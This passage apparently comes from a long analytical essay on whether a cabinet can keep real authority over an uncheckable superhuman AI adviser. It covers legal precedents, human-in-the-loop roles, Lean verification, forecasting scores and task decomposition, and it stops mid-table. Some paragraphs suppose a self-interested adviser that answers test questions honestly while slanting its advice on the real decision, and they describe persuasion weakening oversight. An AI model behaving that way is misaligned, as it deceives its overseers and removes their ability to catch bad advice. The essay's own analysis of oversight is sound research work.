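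Ministers can set ends without understanding how a programme works, as long as somebody describes to them every consequence they would care about. In the climate example, a minister who doesn't follow the chemistry of the particles can still understand that the flights must continue while carbon dioxide stays high. The cabinet can then add a condition, such as that a later government must be able to end the programme safely within ten years, and ask for a new ranking. But the cabinet relies on the adviser to describe the consequences, and if the adviser leaves one out, the cabinet cannot form a view on it.

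The powers to refuse and dismiss have a similar weakness. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal rarely has reason to use its veto. Defenders can answer that a power works even when it is rarely used. A surgeon knows that patients will go elsewhere if enough operations fail, and they need no medical knowledge to notice the failures. This is a good answer for advice that people take often and whose results arrive quickly enough to form a track record. It is weaker for the aerosol programme, which would be well under way before its effect on the monsoon was clear.

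### What courts ask of whoever decides

Courts have had to distinguish decisions from formalities. In the United States, the Packers and Stockyards Act required a full hearing before the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock. Agents challenged one such order in fifty lawsuits. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such an order is invalid if an assistant heard and considered the evidence and arguments and the Secretary did not, because whoever decides must hear the case. The Secretary's own account in the order did not settle whether he had followed the required procedure. The Court left open whether the law let him pass this duty to an assistant, but said that if it did, the assistant would also have to make the order.

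This demand did not entitle each agent to a separate hearing, or require a preliminary report from the examiner who took the testimony. When the dispute returned in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held the order void because the agents had still not had a full hearing. When the dispute came back again in 1941, however, the Court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision.

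Company law has a similar case. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a Chicago company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it to the financier Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. They decided in about two hours, after their chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had spoken for about 20 minutes, and they saw no written valuation. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, despite the premium. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, but these directors had not asked how Van Gorkom arrived at $55. The decision alarmed company boards, and a year later Delaware let companies shield their directors from damages for this kind of carelessness.

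In both cases, the courts looked at what the deciders did beforehand. A cabinet that approved the aerosol programme after a 20-minute presentation would fail either test. If the same cabinet sat through months of hearings, commissioned outside reports and put hundreds of questions to the adviser, it would pass both, but its decision could still barely respond to errors in the rainfall forecast. The courts could fairly treat attention as a substitute for judgement because, with study, the Secretary could have understood the evidence about livestock rates and the directors could have understood how a company is valued. Under *Morgan*, only the party that has weighed the evidence may decide. If that rule applied to advice nobody can follow, the cabinet would have to hand the decision to the adviser or refuse to use the advice.

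### Whether human experts are a fair comparison

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always relied on an assumption like the courts'. He calls it cognitive comparability, a rough parity of mental architecture between those who govern and those they govern. A 200-page judgment may be hard to read, but a diligent citizen could in principle follow it because the judge and the citizen think in the same way. Rost distinguishes this difficulty from opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, which engineers may be able to fix. It is incomprehensible if people could inspect every step and still not follow it.

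The paper is a single-author preprint from April 2026 by Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI. Unlike the climate adviser, the superintelligent system it considers has binding authority over one domain, under a constitution that lets people suspend or dissolve its role. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. He sets six conditions, all of which the system must meet, and finds that it would fail four of them however it was built. He thinks new institutions might repair two of these failures, and that the other two need political theory that does not yet exist. The last column below applies his conditions to an adviser with no binding power.

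| Condition | What it asks | Rost's finding for a governing AI system | The cabinet and its adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for a decision? | Fails; needs new theory | Ministers can defend the ends they chose but not the rainfall forecast |
| Accountability | Can others demand reasons and impose penalties? | Fails at present; better technical tools may help | Voters can remove ministers, but ministers cannot explain the modelling |
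| Corrigibility | Can people correct or stop the system without matching its abilities? | Unsolved at present | Ministers can drop the adviser but cannot safely ground the aircraft at once |
| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and control what it does? | Fails; needs new theory | Ministers can refuse, but the adviser drew up the alternatives |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; new institutions may help | Nothing stops ministers from referring more and more questions to it |
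| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails; new institutions may help | The government has a single adviser and no substitute |

The climate case does better in some respects because ministers stand between the adviser and the public. Voters chose them and can remove them, and they can give their own reasons for preferring lives to farms or farms to lives. How long this protection lasts depends on how much the ministers can still judge for themselves. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. The score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Judges can maintain that distinction because they can assess the defendant without the program, whereas the cabinet has no comparable way to assess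 the monsoon.

The most useful part of the paper explains how checks on authority can fail together. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation met the target and appoint someone else, so a weakness in one check leaves the others working. Rost argues that if legislators could no longer evaluate the bank's performance, all the checks would weaken at once, because each depends on that ability. Judging by results does not easily solve this, since a sufficiently capable system may be the only one able to tell whether the chosen measures capture what people value. For instance, the cabinet could set a target for average rainfall without knowing whether farmers depend more on when the rain falls.

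His worry about subsidiarity applies almost unchanged to advice. A legislature that sees good results in one domain may sensibly refer questions in the next. A crisis can push the system beyond its mandate, and if it succeeds there, the wider mandate is easy to approve. The boundaries between domains are also blurred, so a question about aerosols becomes one about crops and then trade. Each referral may be reasonable and lawful, and ministers could still end up deciding much less for themselves.

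Critics can object that conditions taken from democratic theory will inevitably condemn a ruler whom citizens cannot understand. Rost replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions, since central banks largely meet the accountability condition while sentencing software partly fails the legitimacy condition. This is a fair defence of the conditions as a way of comparing institutions, but a weaker defence of his verdict on superintelligence. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to break the checks that work for human institutions, so those checks fail under a radical gap by definition. The definition does not settle whether a particular government and its adviser have reached that point, or whether better methods of checking could move the point further away.

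Whether the principal can follow the advice matters less than whether anyone independent of the adviser can. One objection is that governments already rely without trouble on particle physicists, who know far more physics than ministers do. But other physicists could check and dispute every part of the 99-author paper in Hardwig's example, just as surgeons and chemists can check one another. In the climate example, by contrast, nobody can follow the modelling of the monsoon.

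### Different purposes for a signature

People may also want a human approver for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person may play in an algorithm's decision:

- correcting its errors and biases, and fitting its output to the particular case;
- providing a backstop, or an emergency stop, if the system breaks down;
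- giving reasons that make the decision legitimate;
- protecting the dignity of the people it affects;
- taking legal liability or blame;
- standing in for other people and their values, or as proof that someone has done something;
- slowing the process down;
- preserving a human job;
- linking the system to its users.

Policymakers rarely specify which of these roles they want the person to play, and Crootof and colleagues argue that without knowing the role, nobody can tell whether the person is helping. They warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice that an algorithm does something badly and simply add a human to the process. This gives the person new tasks that people are known to do badly, such as staying alert for rare failures.

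Human correction can greatly improve a system without making it good. The state of Michigan used a program called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. For a time, it accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of what the reviewers contributed. The reviewers could also investigate and understand individual claims, which the cabinet cannot do with the rainfall forecasts.

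The cabinet is better suited to some of the other roles. It can give public reasons for its choice of ends, and it can hold up the decision until parliament has debated it for a year. Delay is valuable when a programme is hard to reverse, but it also makes the adviser's offer harder to refuse as warming continues. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats authority as specific to each action, so a person may be entitled to propose, redirect or stop a piece of work but not to approve it. On that reading, the cabinet has little authority over which programme is best for the monsoon, somewhat more over what the programmes are for, and a great deal over whether any aircraft take off. The paper recommends delegating routine and reversible actions widely and keeping stronger controls for costly ones that are difficult to undo. Unfortunately, the climate decision is costly and difficult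 to undo, and it is also one of the hardest to control.

The danger of listing so many purposes is that almost any signature will serve one of them. Ben Green, who has studied policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such requirements can make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. The clearest example of such a purpose is taking the blame. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. He had switched an unreliable new navigation system to manual, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. A minister who signs off on an aerosol programme could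 likewise be blamed for a drought they could never have prevented.

Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators should state what role the human plays and judge the arrangement by how well the human fills it. If the law requires the cabinet's approval as a way to catch errors, someone should count the errors the cabinet catches. If the law requires approval only so that someone is accountable for the result, it should not describe that approval as a safeguard against bad advice.

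### Reviewing a plan before it takes effect

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an extreme case of human review. It imagines a "sovereign", an AI system that acts in the world on its own, whose goal is to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. An "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, forecasts what the sovereign would do, and people use the forecast to decide whether to switch the sovereign on. Bostrom calls this step ratification, but approval is not automatic, because the reviewers can say no.

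The oracle could show pictures of the future, give figures for average, highest and lowest well-being, and tell the life stories of several people picked at random. It could also raise matters the reviewers had not thought to ask about. If a preview revealed a mistake in the sovereign's design, people could discard the design and try again. A cabinet could use the same tools to preview the thirtieth year of the aerosol programme.

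Bostrom worries about giving people too much control. Rival factions might accept an impartial process while each expected it to vindicate them, then fight once they saw the verdict. The project's sponsors might lose their nerve if they saw all the sacrifices morality required of them. People who could send back every draft might choose a future fitted too closely to their present tastes, with no room for surprise or growth. He still concludes that it would be prudent to use a preview if one were available, but he would give the reviewer a simple veto that could be used only a few times before the project ended.

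For a government, the first two worries look more like reasons to hold the review. If the programme would dry out one region's farms, the farmers and their representatives have a strong claim to know beforehand, even if knowing makes agreement harder. The limit on vetoes also has a drawback if the adviser may be self-interested. A cabinet with one veto left must accept the current plan or end the project, and that kind of offer gives a self-interested proposer its power. A cabinet that could not rule out such an adviser would want more chances to refuse.

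*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, raises the harder problem that the future is too large to describe in full, so the system has to choose what to point out. If it misunderstands what people value and doesn't know where it has gone wrong, it will not point out the part they would hate. A preview therefore helps most where the system knows that some feature might matter to people but is unsure how much.

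Choosing the life stories at random avoids part of this problem, because the system does not select them. Suppose the aerosol programme would ruin one farmer in a hundred. Twenty random life stories would include at least one ruined farmer only about 18 per cent of the time, but 300 would do so about 95 per cent of the time. Ministers can read 300 short accounts without understanding climate modelling. But the accounts come from the same forecast that nobody can check, so although they can reveal a harm that the system predicted and did not mention, they would miss any harm it failed to predict.

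Bostrom also proposes a principle of epistemic deference. A superintelligence's beliefs are probably true more often than ours on most topics, so he argues that we should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible". This is compatible with previews, which are meant to catch a catastrophic mistake in the system's goals or design, not to correct its beliefs about the world. Ministers would then choose the goals and could veto the result, while the adviser would decide nearly everything in between.

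### Four tests of real authority

The arguments above suggest four questions to ask about any principal that cannot check its adviser.

1. Responsiveness: would the principal have refused if the advice had been unsound?
2. Options outside the menu: can the principal ask for an alternative that the adviser did not offer, and get a serious assessment of it?
3. Refusal at bearable cost: can the principal say no without suffering so much that it will never do so?
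4. Reversal or replacement: can the principal later undo the decision or change its adviser?

Responsiveness can differ between parts of a recommendation, since the cabinet can check the price of the aircraft but not the rainfall forecast. Asking the adviser to explain itself is not enough to raise the score. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, explanations and confidence ratings have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems.

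In the climate example, the power to go beyond the adviser's options means that ministers can propose a small aerosol programme that ends after twenty years and receive an analysis of it as thorough as those of the original three. Governments sometimes adopt options that ministers thought of, which is one sign that the power is real. The power is still limited while only the adviser can assess the new option, because an adviser biased against it can make it look worse than it is.

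The principal partly controls how much it loses by refusing advice. A government that has already begun to close coal plants and build sea walls can reject the aerosol programme for a year or two and lose relatively little. But if it stops all other work while it waits for the recommendation, it will lose more by refusing with each year that passes, however carefully the law protects its right to veto.

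A government may be able to replace its adviser but not reverse the decision it made on that adviser's advice. If the cabinet cancelled its contract with the AI company tomorrow, the particles would still need replenishing. To be able to stop, it has to plan for this before the first flight, for example by cutting emissions fast enough that a later government could reduce the flights gradually. Replacing the adviser also does little good if the government has no way to choose a better one, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised about laypeople faced with rival experts.

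## What people can check unaided, and how well they do it

Someone who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning can sometimes still check the conclusions. A computer can verify some proofs, engineers can test a machine, and anyone can compare old forecasts with what happened. An adviser might also teach people enough to judge for themselves. How much these checks can establish depends on the claim and on whether people carry them out.

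### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest checks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. One 199-page manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls the result unprecedented if true.

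Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can confirm each one. A small core program called the kernel confirms the steps. This fully verifies the proof regardless of who wrote it or why, so a dishonest AI system could not get a false theorem past a sound kernel.

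Lean certifies only that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the statement expresses what was meant, because "a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem" (Naskręcki, 2026, *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*). Suppose the cabinet wants proof that the software controlling the aerosol aircraft never releases more particles in a day than the law permits. The adviser writes the formal statement as "on any day when the fleet is both flying and grounded, the release stays below the limit". No such day exists, so the statement is true of any software, and Lean will accept the proof even if the software is dangerous. A real mistake would be harder to see, since the contradiction could lie among dozens of assumptions.

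Even so, reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig. They wrote on 10 October that, for the release as a whole, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

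The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Lean accepted the model's proof because the model had used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written estimate needs four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker.

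Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader can therefore trust the theorem without being able to trust the explanation. That is enough for someone who only needs the theorem to be true, but not for someone who wants to know why it holds or whether the argument would work in a slightly different case.

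About 42 per cent of the main October results had Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Mathematicians must check the remaining families, more than 200 of them, by reading. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that unformalised results may have faults. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

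The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the model's own checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. That is some evidence, but it was early, and checking a proof can take years. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, and it was not formally verified until November 2026. Some of the new manuscripts are also hard to read. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

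The unverified share may shrink quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. But even if every mathematical result had a Lean proof, Lean could not check most of the climate recommendation. It could confirm that the adviser's program solves its equations to a stated accuracy, but no proof can show that those equations describe the monsoon, because that depends on how the atmosphere behaves.

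### Tests and observed results

A principal can test a physical claim without following the reasoning behind it. The cabinet can find out whether a plane can reach the stratosphere with a full load and release its particles there without understanding aircraft design. Ministers can set the pass mark before the test and send someone to watch. If they set it afterwards, they may need the adviser to tell them whether a surprising result matters.

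Detecting rare failures takes many tests. If a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, the chance of seeing no fault in 1,000 flights is about 37 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent only after about 3,000. In general, ruling out a failure rate of p with 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 3/p trials without a failure. An airline can collect 3,000 flights in a few months. But suppose the aerosol programme gave the monsoon a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. Ruling that out would take about 150 years without a failure, but the programme would last only fifty, and it would have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing without one.

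Scientists can test early effects instead of waiting for slow ones if they know how the two are related. For the monsoon, that relation comes from the adviser's model, so a successful early test supports the forecast only as far as the model is right.

### Track records

A principal can also judge an adviser by its past forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

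Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. Saying 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 100 per cent gives 0.30, because the forecaster expects to be completely wrong three times in ten. Any answer other than 70 per cent gives a worse expected score, so a forecaster that wants a good score has no reason to exaggerate.

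AI systems now have track records by this measure. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the same questions to people and AI models. In its October 2025 results, superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty. The best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, did worse, at 0.101. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, and companies have since released much stronger models.

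Suppose the climate adviser had beaten every human forecaster on thousands of such questions. The cabinet would have good reason to trust its next ordinary forecast, but the monsoon question involves a small probability, and a score is a poor test of small probabilities unless there are many comparable cases. If the true chance of some disaster is 5 per cent, an adviser that gives 1 per cent has an expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse than one that gives 5 per cent. It would take about 475 independent questions of that kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The cabinet has only one, and the difference between 1 and 5 per cent might decide whether the gamble is worth taking.

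The record must also include failures. OpenAI published results for 372 of about 4,000 attempted problems, or 9 per cent. A reader who saw only the published manuscripts would greatly overestimate the model's chances of solving its next problem. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems its model failed to solve.

A self-interested adviser could defeat this method, as it could a spot check, by answering the scored questions honestly and slanting only its answer on the aerosol programme. It would easily tell them apart, because few forecasting tests include questions about which climate programme a government should adopt for fifty years.

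The cabinet could make the questions harder to tell apart by asking for hundreds of regional rainfall forecasts one season ahead, mixing them with routine requests and scoring each forecast when the season ended. This would test the part of the modelling that seasonal forecasts share with the fifty-year forecast, but not any effects that appear only after decades of dimmer sunlight.

### Learning from the adviser

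None of these checks teach the principal how the adviser reaches its conclusions. The best evidence that people can learn what an AI system has learned comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for ideas that were new to strong players.

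Researchers searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it did not already appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters then each tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions that used the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

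The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without instruction, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The grandmasters' scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard in chess because anyone can confirm a program's strength by playing against it. The government's scientists might learn in the same way how dimmer sunlight shifts the tropical rain belt, and become good at predicting the adviser's answers. But they would know more about rain only if they could test the idea on something other than the adviser's output, such as an eruption left out of the lessons.

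The screening also limits the method, because Schut and colleagues dropped ideas that an AI student could not learn from examples. Teaching can pass on the parts of an adviser's knowledge that fit into a few examples, but a forecast that depends on thousands of small interactions may have no parts that can be taught this way.

### How people perform when they do the checking

In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six medical cases to 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against about 85 per cent for the others. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice and part from following bad advice. Either way, medical training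 and a warning about AI errors did not fully protect the doctors, even on cases that doctors can work out for themselves.

Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong advice. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people did tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. According to Lumbroso's summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a language model in an experiment with 308 people. If approval of sound and unsound advice rises by the same amount, responsiveness does not change, though the person may feel much better informed.

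In the 2025 experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with sources or a self-contradictory explanation, both of which gave them something to check. Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. The climate adviser might state that it would rank the adaptation programme first if each aircraft cost more than twice its estimate. The government's accountants could check the price, and another team could enter the higher price and see whether the ranking changed.

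Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal while keeping its flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy hard thinking were the main ones to benefit.

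A person who knows something about food can catch a bad suggestion about it by thinking harder. A minister who makes a monsoon forecast before reading the adviser's gains nothing, because the minister's own guess is not a standard for judging the adviser's forecast. Ministers could usefully write down how they would weigh deaths from heat against lost farms, though, before they see which programme each weighting favours.

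#### Review under pressure

Laboratory tasks give people time and a single question. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to routine checking at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. Engineers there submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of the changes to AI.

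The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it was in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. The share of changes that received automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent.

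This looks like the falling effort in Aghion and Tirole's model, although here the volume of work also rose. It is weaker evidence about responsiveness, because He and colleagues did not measure how many faulty changes reviewers approved. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which could mean that reviewers and automated tools still caught the bad ones, that few bad ones came in, or that some defects had yet to surface. A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

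People also review a smaller share of code as AI does more of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research, a person other than the author reviews about 80 per cent of pull requests that show no sign of AI use. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate is below 30 per cent, down from about 50 per cent for the same group in early 2024. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing of the rest.

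#### Judges who know the answer, and advisers who persuade

People check work best when they have already done it themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

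Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. They also don't show whether the judges would accept good work, because a judge who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. But the study does suggest that people with the right knowledge can reject AI work that looks finished. The climate cabinet has no such judges, since nobody has solved its problem independently.

Advisers are also getting better at winning approval. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. In a separate comparison, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The researchers measured persuasion, not how well people can tell good arguments from bad.

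If an adviser is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong, its persuasion lowers responsiveness. Suppose a cabinet would approve 80 per cent of sound recommendations and 30 per cent of unsound ones, for a responsiveness score of 0.50. If a persuasive adviser reverses three-quarters of the refusals of each kind, approval rises to 95 per cent for sound advice and 82.5 per cent for unsound advice, and the score falls to 0.125. In general, reversing the same share p of both kinds of refusal multiplies the score by 1 − p. The loss would be smaller if true claims are easier to argue for, as they may be. Debate between AI systems is meant to use that advantage, if it exists.

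### What the cabinet can check

The table applies these methods to the climate recommendation.

| Part of the recommendation | Check available before the decision | What the cabinet must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The program solves its equations correctly | A Lean proof, if someone can write one | That the equations describe the real atmosphere |
| The aircraft work and cost what the adviser claims | Test flights and signed contracts | Prices decades from now |
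| The particles behave as predicted | A small release | Behaviour at full scale |
| The programme cools the planet | Comparison with eruptions; scores on short-term forecasts | Cooling over several decades |
| Lives saved outweigh farms lost | Ministers set the weights themselves | That the adviser has listed every important loss |
| The monsoon holds for fifty years | Almost none | Nearly the whole forecast |
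| No better programme exists | Ministers and outsiders can suggest others | The assessment of each suggestion |

Good results in the upper rows make the monsoon forecast more believable only if a mistake that affects the forecast would probably have shown up in those rows too. A fault in how the model handles particles might show up there, but a fault that appears only after decades of dimmer sunlight would not.

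The cabinet can still work out how much its decision depends on the row it cannot check. Suppose it scores the adaptation programme at 60 whatever happens to the monsoon, and the aerosol programme at 100 if the monsoon holds and 20 if it fails. The aerosol programme then scores higher on average if the monsoon has more than a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the adviser puts that chance at 95 per cent, the estimate could be far too high and the aerosol programme would still be the better choice. But if the aerosol programme would score −300 when the monsoon fails, the chance has to exceed 90 per cent, and ministers would need to know whether the true chance was 95 per cent or 85.

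## Splitting a recommendation into parts a person can judge

The cabinet cannot check the claim that the aerosol programme is the best of the three, but it may be able to check smaller claims on which that one depends. Decomposition replaces a claim with sub-claims and a rule for combining the judgements on them. If a sub-claim is still too hard to judge, someone splits it again, and this continues until a person can judge every remaining piece. The result is a tree with the recommendation at the top and the pieces that people judge at the bottom.

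The rule for combining the parts depends on the claim. The programme's total cost is the sum of the costs of aircraft, fuel and crews. The programme is lawful only if it meets every legal condition. The claim that most studies support the forecast is true if more than half of them do, so it can still hold despite a few mistakes about individual studies.

### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

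Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed decomposition as a way to train AI systems for tasks that no person can judge directly. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person breaks a question into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the AI system answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
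4. Training teaches the system to give that answer directly, and the improved system helps with the next round.

At first the system answers at random and the person does all the work. The system then learns to answer the easiest questions, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones with its help, and so on. In the experiments, the system solved five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. It learned almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. But a short program split the problems in place of a person, so the results do not show whether people can split real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

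Their example of a real problem is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person would ask about the usefulness, cost and risks of each and then weigh the answers, which takes value judgements. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the system would learn those judgements too, whereas a cabinet would want to make them itself. The cabinet would also need to see the tree, but iterated amplification discards it after training, and the finished system may reach its answers in a completely different way.

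*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, describes a related thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 helpers. Factored cognition means breaking thought into many small, mostly independent tasks like these.

Ought tested the idea with people in experiments reported in *What we do and why* (2019). A judge had to decide which of two experts had correctly described the opinion in a music review. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who faced the same kind of choice on a smaller point. Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through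 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

OpenAI applied decomposition to a language model soon afterwards. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a model summarised passages of a novel, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People could compare two summaries at any level without reading the book. Collecting judgements from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much. The summaries matched human ones in quality for only about 5 per cent of books, and often left out important details or missed the broader context. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the methods that nobody has evaluated on realistic tasks.

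### The cost of a full tree

If every claim splits into q sub-claims and the splitting goes d levels deep, the lowest level has q to the power d sub-claims. Splitting each claim into five, four levels deep, produces 625. In the thought experiment with 100 helpers, two levels make 10,000 tasks of 15 minutes each, or 2,500 hours, and a third level would bring the total to about 250,000 hours.

AI systems can do this work faster, but extra levels still take time and can introduce mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested language models that process a long text by calling further models on parts of it. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks, but a second level reduced it. In one comparison, the run time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Debate is meant to avoid working through a full tree by letting an opponent choose which piece to examine.

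### Errors among thirty pieces

Suppose a recommendation is sound only if all 30 of its parts are true, and a judge rules correctly on each part 95 per cent of the time. The judge will get all 30 right only about 21 per cent of the time (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). To get all 30 right 95 per cent of the time, the judge would need to be 99.8 per cent accurate on each part.

A cabinet might respond by tolerating a few failures. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that errors on different pieces are independent and that an unsound recommendation has exactly one false piece.

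| Rule for approval | Sound recommendations approved | Unsound recommendations approved | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per piece, and all 30 must pass | 21% | 1% | 0.20 |
| One judge per piece, and at least 27 must pass | 94% | 83% | 0.11 |
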